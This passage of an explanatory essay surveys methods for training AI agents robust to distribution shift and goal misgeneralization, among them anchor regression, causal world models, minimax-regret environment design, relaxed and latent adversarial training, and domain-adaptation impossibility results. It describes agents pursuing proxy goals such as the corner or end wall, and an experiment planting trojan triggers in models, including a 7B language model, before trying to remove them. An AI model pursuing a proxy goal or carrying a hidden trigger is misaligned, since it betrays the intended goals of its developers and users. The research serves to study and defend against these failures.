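Ignoring an input also has a cost, since its correlation with the outcome is useful as long as nothing shifts. Suppose that moving away from the ordinary weight of 1 adds $(b_U - 1)^2$ to the error without a shift. The total to minimize is then $(b_U-1)^2 + g(4+|b_U|)^2$, leaving out the parts of the error that do not depend on this input:

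| $g$ | Total with weight 1 | Total with weight 0 | Best weight | Total with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 0.55 | 2.27 |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 25 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 10 | 250 | 161 | 0 | 161 |

The best weight shrinks as $g$ grows and is exactly zero from $g = 0.25$ onwards. Kostin and colleagues prove the general version: once the possible unseen shift is large enough, the optimal predictor abstains, meaning that it puts no weight on the directions in which that shift can occur. (An agent that has to act cannot simply leave out an input in this way, so caution means something different for it.)

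If shifts occur only in seen directions ($g = 0$), however, the risk of the best predictor levels off as $h$ grows. Anchor regression achieves this, but like ordinary regression, it generally leaves some weight on unseen directions. Kostin and colleagues find that if all deployment shifts are in unseen directions, the worst-case risks of anchor regression and ordinary regression grow at the same rate.

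All of this depends on $C$, the bound on the true coefficients. Without it, $K$ can be arbitrarily large, and any unseen shift, however small, makes the worst-case risk infinite for every predictor. The trainer has to choose $C$, much as other trainers choose a radius, because the training data do not reveal the part of $\beta$ it concerns. Causal structure therefore removes the need to guess the size of a shift, but only in seen directions. In unseen directions, the trainer has to guess both the size of the shift and the strength of the unknown effects.

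### A test on gene expression

Kostin and colleagues tested their predictor on measurements from single cells in which experimenters had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. They predicted each of 28 genes that were always active in untreated cells from the three other genes most strongly related to it. They trained on 10,691 untreated cells and 20 cells in which one of the three input genes had been suppressed. They tested on a mix of more cells with that same gene suppressed and cells with one of the other two input genes suppressed. Cells with one of these other genes suppressed were the unseen shifts, and made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test data.

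Anchor regression and a related method had the lowest errors when there were no unseen shifts, but both did worse than ordinary regression when the mixture included them. In those mixtures, the predictor that allowed for unseen directions did better than all three. Its advantage grew with the share of unseen shifts, and its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts got stronger.

This result is encouraging, because real gene activity need not follow the linear model, and Kostin and colleagues call it surprising. It also shows that a robust method can do worse than ordinary training if it guards against the wrong shifts. But the experiment tests the predictor and not the guarantee, because the experimenters set $K$ to 1 and the shift strength to 50 for all 28 genes without showing that these values bound the real effects. They also knew that unseen shifts would come through the three inputs,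 which many trainers would not know.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, instead assume that an agent already copes with a wide range of shifts and ask what it must have learned. They model the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and a utility function scores the outcome.

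A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by fixing its value or adding 3 to it. Richens and Everitt's examples include moving an object to a new position in a game. A mixture applies several local interventions, each with a given probability. The agent is told which mixture is being used and has to respond well without further training.

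Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret (no shortfall from the best achievable utility) under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the whole causal network upstream of the utility, including variables the agent never observes. This holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are finely tuned. If regret is small, the policies determine an approximate network, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out an optimal policy for any such shift, and a slightly inaccurate model is enough to work out a policy with small regret.

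The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, give an example in which the agent earns 1 if its decision matches a variable $A$, which is either 0 or 1. Another variable, $B$, may influence $A$. When an experimenter sets $B$ to 0, the agent chooses 0, so $A = 0$ must be at least as likely as $A = 1$. To find the exact probability, the experimenter sets $B$ to 0 with probability $q$ and otherwise forces $A$ to be 1. If $p$ is the probability that $A = 0$ when $B = 0$, the chance that $A = 0$ in this mixture is $qp$. An optimal agent switches its decision when that chance is one half:

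$$q\,p = \tfrac12, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1}{2q}.$$

The switch comes at $q = 5/7$, which gives $p = 0.7$. Repeating the procedure with $B$ set to 1 gives a probability of 0.1, so $B$ influences $A$. An experimenter can reconstruct the probabilities and the causal diagram from the agent's decisions, without the agent having to report either.

In the same example, an agent that tolerates a regret of 0.05 can switch anywhere between $q \approx 0.68$ and $q = 0.75$, so the experimenter can only narrow $p$ to between about 0.67 and 0.74. If $B$ changed the probability of $A$ by 0.02, the experimenter might not detect the connection from these decisions.

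Here, saying that the agent has "learned" a causal model means only that its policies contain the same information as one. The theorem doesn't show that the agent stores such a model in any recognizable form, or that training will produce an agent of this kind. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data leave the causal structure undetermined, no learning method can guarantee low regret under all of these shifts. For instance, we generally can't tell from data on two correlated variables alone which one causes the other. Kostin and colleagues quantify the harm from this kind of ignorance in the linear case.

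### Relaxing the assumptions

Richens and Everitt's main theorems assume that decisions do not affect the environment. This is reasonable for a system that classifies images, but not for a robot or for the CoinRun agent, whose moves change what happens next. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption could be dropped. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that an agent which adapts to shifts must have learned the causal model even when its actions affect the environment.

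Their workshop paper on causal discovery gives an algorithm for this case. To use it, an experimenter needs the agent's optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, a complete specification of the utility, and advance knowledge of the mechanisms through which the decision directly affects other variables. These requirements would be hard to meet for a real system, but the algorithm is useful for showing that the agent's policies contain information about causal structure.

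*General agents contain world models* (2025) varies the agent's tasks instead of its environment. It shows that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict how its actions change the state of the environment. This predictive model is less than a full causal model, because it need not include the causal relations between variables at the same moment.

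*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) obtains similar results by assuming low average regret, which allows an agent to do badly on some tasks and choose its actions partly at random. In one family of tasks, the agent bets on whether an action will produce a certain result more than $k$ times in $n$ attempts. The value of $k$ at which it switches its bet indicates the probability it acts on. The upper bound on the error in the recovered probabilities has one main term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and another proportional to average regret. With $n = 1$, an agent can do well without an accurate model.

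Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of their environment. Low regret then no longer determines the underlying dynamics, but it still requires the agent's memory to distinguish histories that lead to different results on the tasks. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test. The collection of tasks therefore plays the same role as an uncertainty set, in that the results don't settle what happens outside it.

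A causal model can also help an agent that has not been told which shift occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats the shift as an unknown intervention. The agent keeps a joint belief about the intervention and the current state, and uses it to plan. The paper proves that the value of a plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on. But someone has to supply the causal model and the initial belief, and if that belief gives a shift zero probability, updating it cannot raise that probability.

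### The goal remains an assumption

None of these extensions explains where an agent's goal comes from. Richens and Everitt assume a known, fixed utility function and consider only changes to the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm needs the full utility function as input, and the work on multi-step tasks gives the agent its goals. The theorems are therefore about competence under shift, and applying them to goal misgeneralization requires deciding which utility function to use.

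If the utility is the intended one, collecting the coin, then low regret under every mixture of local interventions includes low regret when the coin moves. An agent that meets this condition already gets the coin wherever it is, so the theorem assumes the good behaviour that a designer hopes to establish. If the utility is instead reaching the end wall, an agent that reaches it under every shift must have learned whatever affects its chances of getting there, such as enemies and pits. If the coin doesn't affect those chances, the theorem gives no reason to think the agent has learned anything about the coin.

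A better causal model would not determine which of these goals the agent has, because Richens and Everitt's sufficiency result applies to any utility over the modelled variables. Causal structure helps to find levels that distinguish the two goals only if someone has already modelled the coin's position as a variable that can change independently.

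## Letting an adversary choose the training situations

A trainer who doesn't know which feature of the world matters can use a search program to help choose the training situations. The trainer supplies a large space of situations, the program searches for those in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance, and the agent trains on them. If the agent has learned a proxy goal, the search should find situations that expose it, even when nobody knows what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues make this case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, with two theorems and maze experiments.

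### Levels that separate two goals

In their terminology, a level is one fully specified environment. In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner is a proxy for going to the cheese. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training on it never penalizes a policy that is optimal for the proxy. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy gets a return on the intended goal that is more than a fixed amount $C$ below the best achievable.

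"At least one" matters because a proxy can leave the agent free to do anything. Suppose walls cut off the corner but not the cheese. No policy can reach the corner, so all policies are equally good under the proxy. The level counts as distinguishing because at least one of these policies avoids the cheese, although an agent with the proxy goal might still get it by luck.

As before, $\alpha$ is the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ is their larger share in deployment.

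### What the two objectives permit

Let $V(\pi; x)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $x$ on the intended goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Regret is then

$$G(\pi; x) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; x) - V(\pi; x).$$

Training in practice stops somewhat short of the optimum, so both theorems concern policies within some small $\varepsilon$ of it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average return over the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy can be within $\varepsilon$ of the best average training return and still be optimal for the proxy in deployment, where it falls more than $\beta C$ short on the intended goal. One such policy pursues the proxy in every level, in the way that is worst for the intended goal. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels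 make up a fraction $\alpha$ of training, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in a fraction $\beta$ of levels. With $\alpha = 1\%$, $\varepsilon = 2\%$, $\beta = 90\%$ and $C = 0.8$, the policy falls at most 0.01 short in training, within the allowed 0.02, and more than 0.72 short in deployment.

The condition $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ allows for a proxy that loses the whole return in distinguishing levels. If the proxy loses only half of that return in the training levels, the same argument permits it up to $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible and does not account for inductive bias. When $\alpha = 0$, as in the original CoinRun training, even perfect optimization ($\varepsilon = 0$) does not rule out such a policy.

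The alternative is to minimize the highest expected regret over all distributions of levels:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\,[G(\pi; x)]$$

This objective, minimax regret, is worst-case training with regret as the loss and every distribution over the level space in the uncertainty set. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum has an average return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on every distribution over the level space, including the one in deployment. This holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle act optimally in each one, and the lowest achievable maximum regret is therefore zero. They also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on every such distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the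 minimax regret optimum.

The two theorems use $\varepsilon$ for different quantities. For ordinary training it is an average shortfall, while for minimax regret it is the largest shortfall in any level, since $Q$ can put all its probability on one level. An agent that always pursues the cheese but gets stuck in one unusual maze therefore has a high maximum regret. The minimax regret theorem establishes what follows if training achieves a low maximum regret, but not how hard that is to achieve.

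The guarantee also assumes that the adversary always finds the highest regret. If the adversary can fall short by $\delta$, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon + \delta$. Suppose an agent's regret is 0.80 in its worst level, but the adversary can find at most 0.02. Then $\delta$ is at least 0.78 and the guarantee is nearly worthless, though the training results would look normal.

Training can also stall when the agent cannot see the whole level. Imagine levels with a reward behind one of two identical doors and time to open only one. Someone who knew the level would score 1, while an agent that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average. Its regret is therefore 0.5, and no policy has a lower maximum. A policy can then have a regret of 0.5 in every other level, including levels it could easily have solved, and still count as optimal. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment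 Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe how the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret cannot fall further, so learning stagnates. Their stricter objective keeps the bound on the worst regret but also requires sensible behaviour in the remaining levels, and in their experiments the agents went on learning.

### Why regret instead of return

An adversary that only minimized the agent's return could wall off the cheese. Every policy scores zero in such a level, so the worst case no longer depends on what the agent has learned. The table compares an agent that seeks the cheese with one that seeks the corner, and leaves out the small penalty for taking longer.

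| Level | Return, cheese-seeker | Return, corner-seeker | Regret, cheese-seeker | Regret, corner-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agents have the same worst-case return but different worst-case regret. No agent can score above zero in an unsolvable level, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing one.

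A solvable level can cause the same problem. If the best achievable return in some levels is 0.1, an agent that gets 0.1 there can't raise its worst-case return by getting more than 0.1 in other levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried return-minimizing adversaries in the cheese game. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels these adversaries stored for training were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary corner levels. The agents did badly even with the cheese in its usual place, probably because they rarely received any reward to learn from.

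### Cheese, dishes and keys

The main experiments used three games, each in a maze of 13 by 13 squares. The first is the game with the cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese lies on a dish in ordinary levels and away from it in distinguishing ones, and touching either object ends the episode. In the third, the agent earns points by opening chests, using one key for each. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to pick up every key. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that has learned to seek keys wastes time collecting more than it needs.

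The researchers varied $\alpha$ from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested every agent on levels from the distinguishing generator. They compared three ways of choosing training levels:

- Domain randomization draws new levels from the fixed training distribution. This is the ordinary method.
- Prioritized level replay (PLR) also draws levels from that distribution, but estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096. The agent trains on levels from the store.
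- ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to the stored levels, so that one useful level can give rise to many similar ones.

PLR and ACCEL belong to a family of methods called unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, mainly to make agents learn faster and become more capable.

Both need to estimate regret, which requires knowing the best possible return. The simpler estimator takes the highest return the agent has achieved in that level and subtracts its current average. But if an agent has always walked past the cheese in some level, its highest and average returns there are both zero, so the estimated regret is zero when the true regret is close to one. The other estimator computes the best possible return exactly, by finding the shortest path to the cheese or by checking 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and chests. This is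 feasible in a small maze, but nobody has such a calculation for most real tasks.

With domain randomization, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up around 10% of training in the corner and key games, and 1% in the dish game. The failing agents were competent. They did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they went efficiently to the corner or the dish. All the regret-based methods learned the intended goal in the corner game when distinguishing levels made up 1% of training, and some learned it at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

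That last result is remarkable because, by a rough count from the paper's settings, only about 16 of the roughly 1.6 million new levels ACCEL draws during a run in the corner game would come from the distinguishing generator. Once one of those levels enters the store, its high regret keeps it there, and ACCEL edits it to make more levels like it.

Longer training with domain randomization was not a substitute for regret-based training. In the dish game, extending domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion fixed the failure at a share of one in 1,000, but at smaller shares it still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per step because they need extra attempts to estimate regret, but that is much less than the sevenfold increase in steps.

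The dish game also shows the effect of inductive bias. The agent's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, which made the dish easier to learn from. When the experimenters marked each once, all the methods were fairly robust even at small $\alpha$. Extra copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. In another variation, the misplaced cheese appeared only within a square around the corner. Domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the square, while regret-based methods sometimes produced agents that could find cheese anywhere.

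These results fall short of the minimax optimum. When the researchers fixed one maze and moved the cheese through 122 positions, they found some where a trained agent still failed. In the key game, ACCEL with the simpler regret estimator did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels of that game have few chests, so an agent seldom gets a high return there by accident, and the estimator understates its regret in the levels that matter most. ACCEL's greater freedom then hurt its performance, because it followed the misleading estimates further than PLR did.

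### What the search has to be given

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the level space contains distinguishing levels, that the agent can train on those levels once the search has found them, and that the reward is correct on those levels. They do not assume that anyone knows the proxy.

At $\alpha = 0$, the first two assumptions depend on how the levels are edited. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits added or removed walls and moved the mouse's starting position, but not the cheese. A corner-seeker therefore has zero regret in every generated or edited level, so no adversary restricted to these levels can expose it. Minimax regret is defined over all distributions on the level space, but in practice the uncertainty set contains only those that the generator and the edits can produce.

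The researchers then added a final edit that moved the cheese to a random position. With this edit, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels even at $\alpha = 0$, with either regret estimator, and this could prevent the failure. In another version, the final edit moved the cheese to a random position only with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise put it back in the corner. This version did worse than one whose edits never moved the cheese, because editing a rare distinguishing level usually turned it into an ordinary one. The learning method was much the same throughout, and the outcome depended on how the edits placed the cheese.

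The trainer doesn't have to know in advance which features matter. Someone had to include the position of the cheese among the things that could vary, but nobody had to suspect that it was important. If a level has fifty adjustable features, edits can vary all of them and regret can identify the ones that matter. This is an advantage over sets built from known shifts, where the trainer chooses both the features and how far they may move. The trainer still has to specify a wide enough space of situations, which is difficult. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to simulators, and to models trained to generate playable environments, as sources of very varied situations. But a simulator can still hold fixed whatever its builders took for granted, such as the background conditions that Shah and colleagues mention. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that if no distinguishing level is available before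 deployment, the problem calls for different assumptions, such as an agent that can ask for help.

The assumption about reward is easy to satisfy in a maze, where code can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese, but harder to satisfy when people judge the results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong precisely in unusual situations. An adversary could make this worse. If a faulty reward allows an absurdly high return in some strange level, an agent that has not exploited the fault will appear to have high regret there, and the adversary will keep presenting that level until the agent exploits the fault.

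The authors argue that the method should suit more capable systems because a more capable system is also a better adversary and could detect or construct rare situations that a weaker search would miss. This is a plausible reply to the worry that goal misgeneralization grows more dangerous with skill, and the experiments partly support it, since better adversaries and better regret estimates usually helped. But the best results relied on an exact solver, and a more capable system does not automatically have a correct reward or an accurate estimate of the best possible return. The agent also improves along with the adversary. Go programs that trained against adversaries still lost to newly trained adversaries, even though Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Some failures may also depend on inputs that no efficient search can find.

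### Describing a situation instead of building it

ACCEL and similar methods search over levels that a computer can run. For language models, the equivalent is to search for text that produces bad output. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) did this with a classifier meant to filter out story continuations in which someone gets hurt. It used several techniques, including a tool to help people write difficult examples.

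*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) starts from situations that nobody can write out in full, such as future events that no one can predict in detail. It develops Paul Christiano's proposal to ask the adversary only for a description of the situation, called a "pseudo-input". For example, the adversary could propose "an input that reports the outbreak of a certain war" without composing the report.

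The goal is also more modest than good performance everywhere. The model only has to behave acceptably, which allows for honest mistakes and for doing nothing of interest. Christiano set two requirements for pseudo-inputs. It should be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if the model fails on any, it should be easy for the adversary to find one. The first requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass a test that assumes its failure.

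The case for looking so hard for rare failures does not depend on deployment shift. Hubinger considers a model that has behaved acceptably in $m$ training steps and will take $n$ more in deployment, under identical conditions. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in deployment is

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million clean steps in training, the risk of a failure during a million steps of deployment is about one half. He calls the starting assumption conservative, since one might hope that random failures are rarer than it implies. But a clean record alone is reassuring only when deployment is much shorter than training, and a widely used system would hardly meet that condition.

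Hubinger would rather not rely on a sharp rule about which descriptions to allow. He approximates the overall risk by the most dangerous single description $d$:

$$\Pr(\text{unacceptable}) \;\approx\; \max_{d}\; \Pr(d)\,\Pr(\text{unacceptable} \mid d)$$

Suppose 10% of deployment inputs ask for financial advice and the model behaves unacceptably on 0.1% of those, which adds 0.01% to the total risk. If 0.1% of inputs report a war and the model would behave unacceptably on half of them, that adds 0.05%, so the adversary should choose the war. The probability of a description times the failure rate under it never exceeds the true risk, because the failures under one description are only some of all failures. Unlike an uncertainty set, which either contains a distribution or does not, this method weights every description by its probability, which someone has to supply.

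However, nobody can run a model on a description, so an overseer has to understand the model's internal workings to predict what it would do. Hubinger's overseer is a person assisted by the model or by an older version of it that people still trust. An overseer that cannot see inside the model should remain uncertain, and that uncertainty is enough to reject the model. The hard part is finding a model that is both competitive and transparent enough to pass. Hubinger concludes that the proposal should mostly work if such transparency is achievable, and otherwise has little chance.

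### Perturbing the model's activations

Latent adversarial training avoids the need for an overseer by searching inside the network. A neural network turns its input into successive lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. Let $f$ be the layers up to a chosen point and $g$ the layers after it. The adversary leaves the input $x_i$ alone and adds a disturbance $\delta_i$ of at most size $r$ to the activations, while training still demands the original correct output $y_i$:

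$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \sum_i\; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le r}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Earlier researchers had used the method against small, deliberate changes to images. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied it to failures that developers have not identified. They hypothesized that a network's activations represent concepts compactly, so a small change to the activations can cause a failure whose trigger would be very hard to find among all possible inputs.

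To test this, they first planted trojans, hidden responses to particular triggers, in several models. They then trained the models further on clean data, with adversarial disturbances to either the activations (latent training) or the input. For text, the input-level version disturbed the numerical encoding of the words. In image classification, latent training gave the better trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness throughout. Its improvement in the area under the trade-off curve was 68% greater than that of input-level training, both for 18 types of attack absent from training and for trojans triggered by a patch on the image, but only 1.5% greater for trojans triggered by natural features. In text classification, the advantage was about 1%.

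The results for a language model with 7 billion parameters were mixed. Latent training removed the trojans better when the clean data came from one dataset, and input-level training removed the same trojans better when the data came from another. Some settings of either method entrenched the trojans. Input-level training also made the image model more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks at most of the points Casper and colleagues measured. So guarding against one set of disturbances can increase the risk from others, as Kostin and colleagues found with unseen shifts in gene activity.

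A limit on disturbances to activations is still an uncertainty set. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) showed how adversarial changes to inputs fit into worst-case training over a transport ball. The latent version applies the ball to activations instead, and limits the disturbance to each example rather than the average over all of them. The set then covers a new situation only if its activations at the chosen layer lie within $r$ of those of some training example. The set is therefore an assumption about how the network represents situations absent from training. If a layer doesn't encode the coin's position, no disturbance to that layer can represent moving the coin.

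Distances in this space have no plain meaning, so a designer who can judge whether a coin might move four tiles has no similar way to judge how far the activations of layer 4 might move. Casper and colleagues report that results are sensitive to the choice of layer and that they know of no principled way to choose the size. They picked layers by trying several and comparing ordinary and robust performance, but a developer could not measure robustness to a failure that is truly unforeseen. The ball also contains activations that no real input produces. Casper and colleagues think this gives the method its potential, because the adversary can produce failures without finding the inputs that trigger them, but it also means that training may guard against situations that cannot occur.

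For learned goals, the most important assumption is probably the fixed output $y_i$, which treats the right response as the same for every situation in the ball. That is reasonable for a model that should never produce certain content in any context. It fails for the CoinRun agent, because disturbing its activations while still training it to run right would only make it pursue the proxy more reliably. Minimax regret avoids this problem by scoring behaviour separately in each new level, but it requires levels that someone can run.

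Later work has moved towards cases where the fixed output makes sense. In the targeted version, the adversary pushes the activations towards a particular harmful behaviour, and the model learns to resist. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines how latent training affects the way a model internally represents refusing a request. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a better balance between robustness and compute without retraining all of a model's parameters. Targeting is less ambitious than the original method because someone has to name the harmful behaviour, but the trainer still does not need to know what would trigger it.

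*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) takes this idea furthest. Its adversary perturbs a model's activations to push it towards agreeing with undesirable statements about its own personality, and training teaches the model to keep disagreeing. The hope is that a trait that withstands this pressure will persist in more situations than one learned from ordinary examples. That requires a link between the model's answers about itself and its behaviour in new situations, and no choice of perturbation radius can provide that link.

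## The case that no tractable set is enough

An adversary can find which features matter within a space of situations, but someone has to supply the space. A sceptic can argue that for an advanced AI system no such space would be good enough. The set of all distributions covers every dangerous situation, but nobody could compute its worst case. A tractable set is one whose worst case a trainer can find in practice and on which someone can score behaviour. The sceptic claims that every tractable set leaves out situations that matter, and reasons as follows:

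1. Worst-case training constrains behaviour only in the situations that the uncertainty set covers.
2. An advanced system will meet situations that no tractable set covers.
3. In some of these, a policy that behaved perfectly in training would cause a catastrophe.
4. Nobody can rely on inductive bias to rule out such policies.

The claim about what training constrains has a short proof. Theorists have proved parts of the claim about coverage, under assumptions that may not hold for real systems. The claims about catastrophe and inductive bias are conjectures.

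### Policies that agree in training

Let $S$ be a set of situations to which every distribution in $U$ gives probability 1, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be two policies that behave identically throughout $S$. They then have the same loss in each situation in $S$, so for every $Q$ in $U$

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}\,[\ell(\pi_1; X)] = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}\,[\ell(\pi_2; X)].$$

Taking the supremum over $U$ on both sides shows that the policies have the same worst-case loss. They also have the same worst-case regret, because the best achievable return in a situation doesn't depend on the policy. The wall-runner and the coin-seeker were such a pair when no training level had a displaced coin.

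The number of such policies grows quickly with the number of situations outside $S$. If there are 20 such situations and each allows two responses, any policy on $S$ can be extended to them in $2^{20}$ ways, which is over a million. Worst-case training over $S$ scores all of these extensions equally.

Approximate agreement causes a similar problem. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and every distribution in $U$ gives probability at most $\eta$ to the situations where the policies differ. Their worst-case losses then differ by at most $\eta$, so a trainer who stops within $\eta$ of the optimum could end up with either.

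The proof does not imply that inductive bias will lead to a bad policy, and it covers only training that judges a policy by its scores on $S$. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and four co-authors give an example of what such training can miss. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward is for light. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants button presses both press as often as they can. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but training that selects agents only by their actions cannot use that timing to tell the two apart. A trainer who could read an agent's goal from its internal workings could do so, though Hubinger and colleagues considered that out of reach at the time.

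A learner can also treat possible disagreement between hypotheses as a warning. MIT's *Lecture 18* (2026) describes a defence for a learner that may decline to answer. The defence looks for two hypotheses that agree on the training sample but disagree on the new input.

### When the data leave the answer open

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a work surface that held only mugs and ingredients. In deployment, a vase is in the way. Breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are compatible with the robot's training data. The designer could add vases to that data, but Plaut doubts that anyone could do the same for every object and circumstance in a general environment.

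Research on domain adaptation, which studies how to learn from one distribution and perform on another, makes this ambiguity precise. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner that has labelled examples from training and unlabelled examples from deployment. They examine three assumptions that might make the task possible:

- The inputs in training and deployment have similar distributions.
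- Some classifier available to the learner has a low error on both.
- The label that goes with each input stays the same, so there is only an X-shift.

They prove that if either of the first two assumptions is missing, the others do not guarantee success for any learning algorithm that has no labelled examples from deployment.

A small example shows why similar inputs matter. Suppose all the training inputs are numbers below 10 with the label "safe", and all the deployment inputs are above 10. Every number might be safe, or those above 10 might be dangerous. In either case, a simple rule gets everything right, and each number's label stays the same between training and deployment. But the learner receives the same data in both cases, and the correct deployment labels are opposite, so its deployment error is at least one half in at least one case.

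Reweighting the training examples to match the deployment inputs does not remove the difficulty. Ben-David and colleagues show that two tasks can look identical in the available data even though reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly harms it on the other.

In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner later made much stronger assumptions, including that some classifier in a small class makes no errors in deployment. Even then, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), they obtained the same kind of lower bound when labels vary smoothly from one input to the next. They also found settings in which most of the examples can be unlabelled examples from deployment. Those are easy to collect, but not before anyone knows what deployment will look like.

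The best reply to these theorems is that real tasks are not arbitrary functions. An impossibility theorem of this kind shows that every learner fails on some task in a large class, and coffee-making need not be that task. A robot that knew how people usually treat vases would not consider the three possibilities equally likely. There are positive results too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out a well-known bound due to Ben-David and collaborators, which has the form

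$$\text{deployment error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \text{discrepancy} + \text{shared error}.$$

The discrepancy measures how well the available classifiers can tell the two input distributions apart, and the shared error is the lowest combined error that any one of those classifiers achieves on both distributions. If both are small, good performance carries over. But without labels from deployment, the trainer cannot measure the shared error and must assume it is small. *From Approximation to Emergence* also includes an impossibility result for inputs outside the training data, where making the two distributions look alike cannot supply the missing labels. The reply therefore depends on knowledge of the task from a source other than the training labels. A system may well have such knowledge, but the theorems do not establish that it does.

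### Situations that do not exist yet

Plaut points out that the world keeps changing, so even if a trainer could include every situation possible today, an agent may eventually face one that was not possible when it was trained. Hubinger and colleagues also note that people often want machine learning to solve new problems, and that a rule against any shift would prevent them from giving a system a truly new one.

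However, a new situation may not differ from earlier ones in ways that matter. A robot can make coffee in a kitchen built after its training if the kitchen works like older ones. Many failures also involve situations that existed before training. Plaut cites the National Transportation Safety Board's finding that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing the street outside a crosswalk. People already crossed streets this way, so the car's designers could have included such crossings in the training set.

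New situations will almost certainly occur. The sceptic must also claim that some of them will be distinguishing situations and that nothing similar enough was available earlier. That is plausible for a technology that may change society a great deal, but nobody has shown how common such situations would be.

### Systems that change what they meet

Some shifts happen because of the model itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. Its expected loss in use is then

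$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(\theta; X)].$$

Here each choice of $\theta$ leads to its own distribution $D(\theta)$, whereas in ordinary training the distribution stays fixed while $\theta$ changes. The worst-case guarantee for the chosen model $\theta^*$ applies only if $U$ contains $D(\theta^*)$, but the trainer has to choose $U$ before knowing $\theta^*$.

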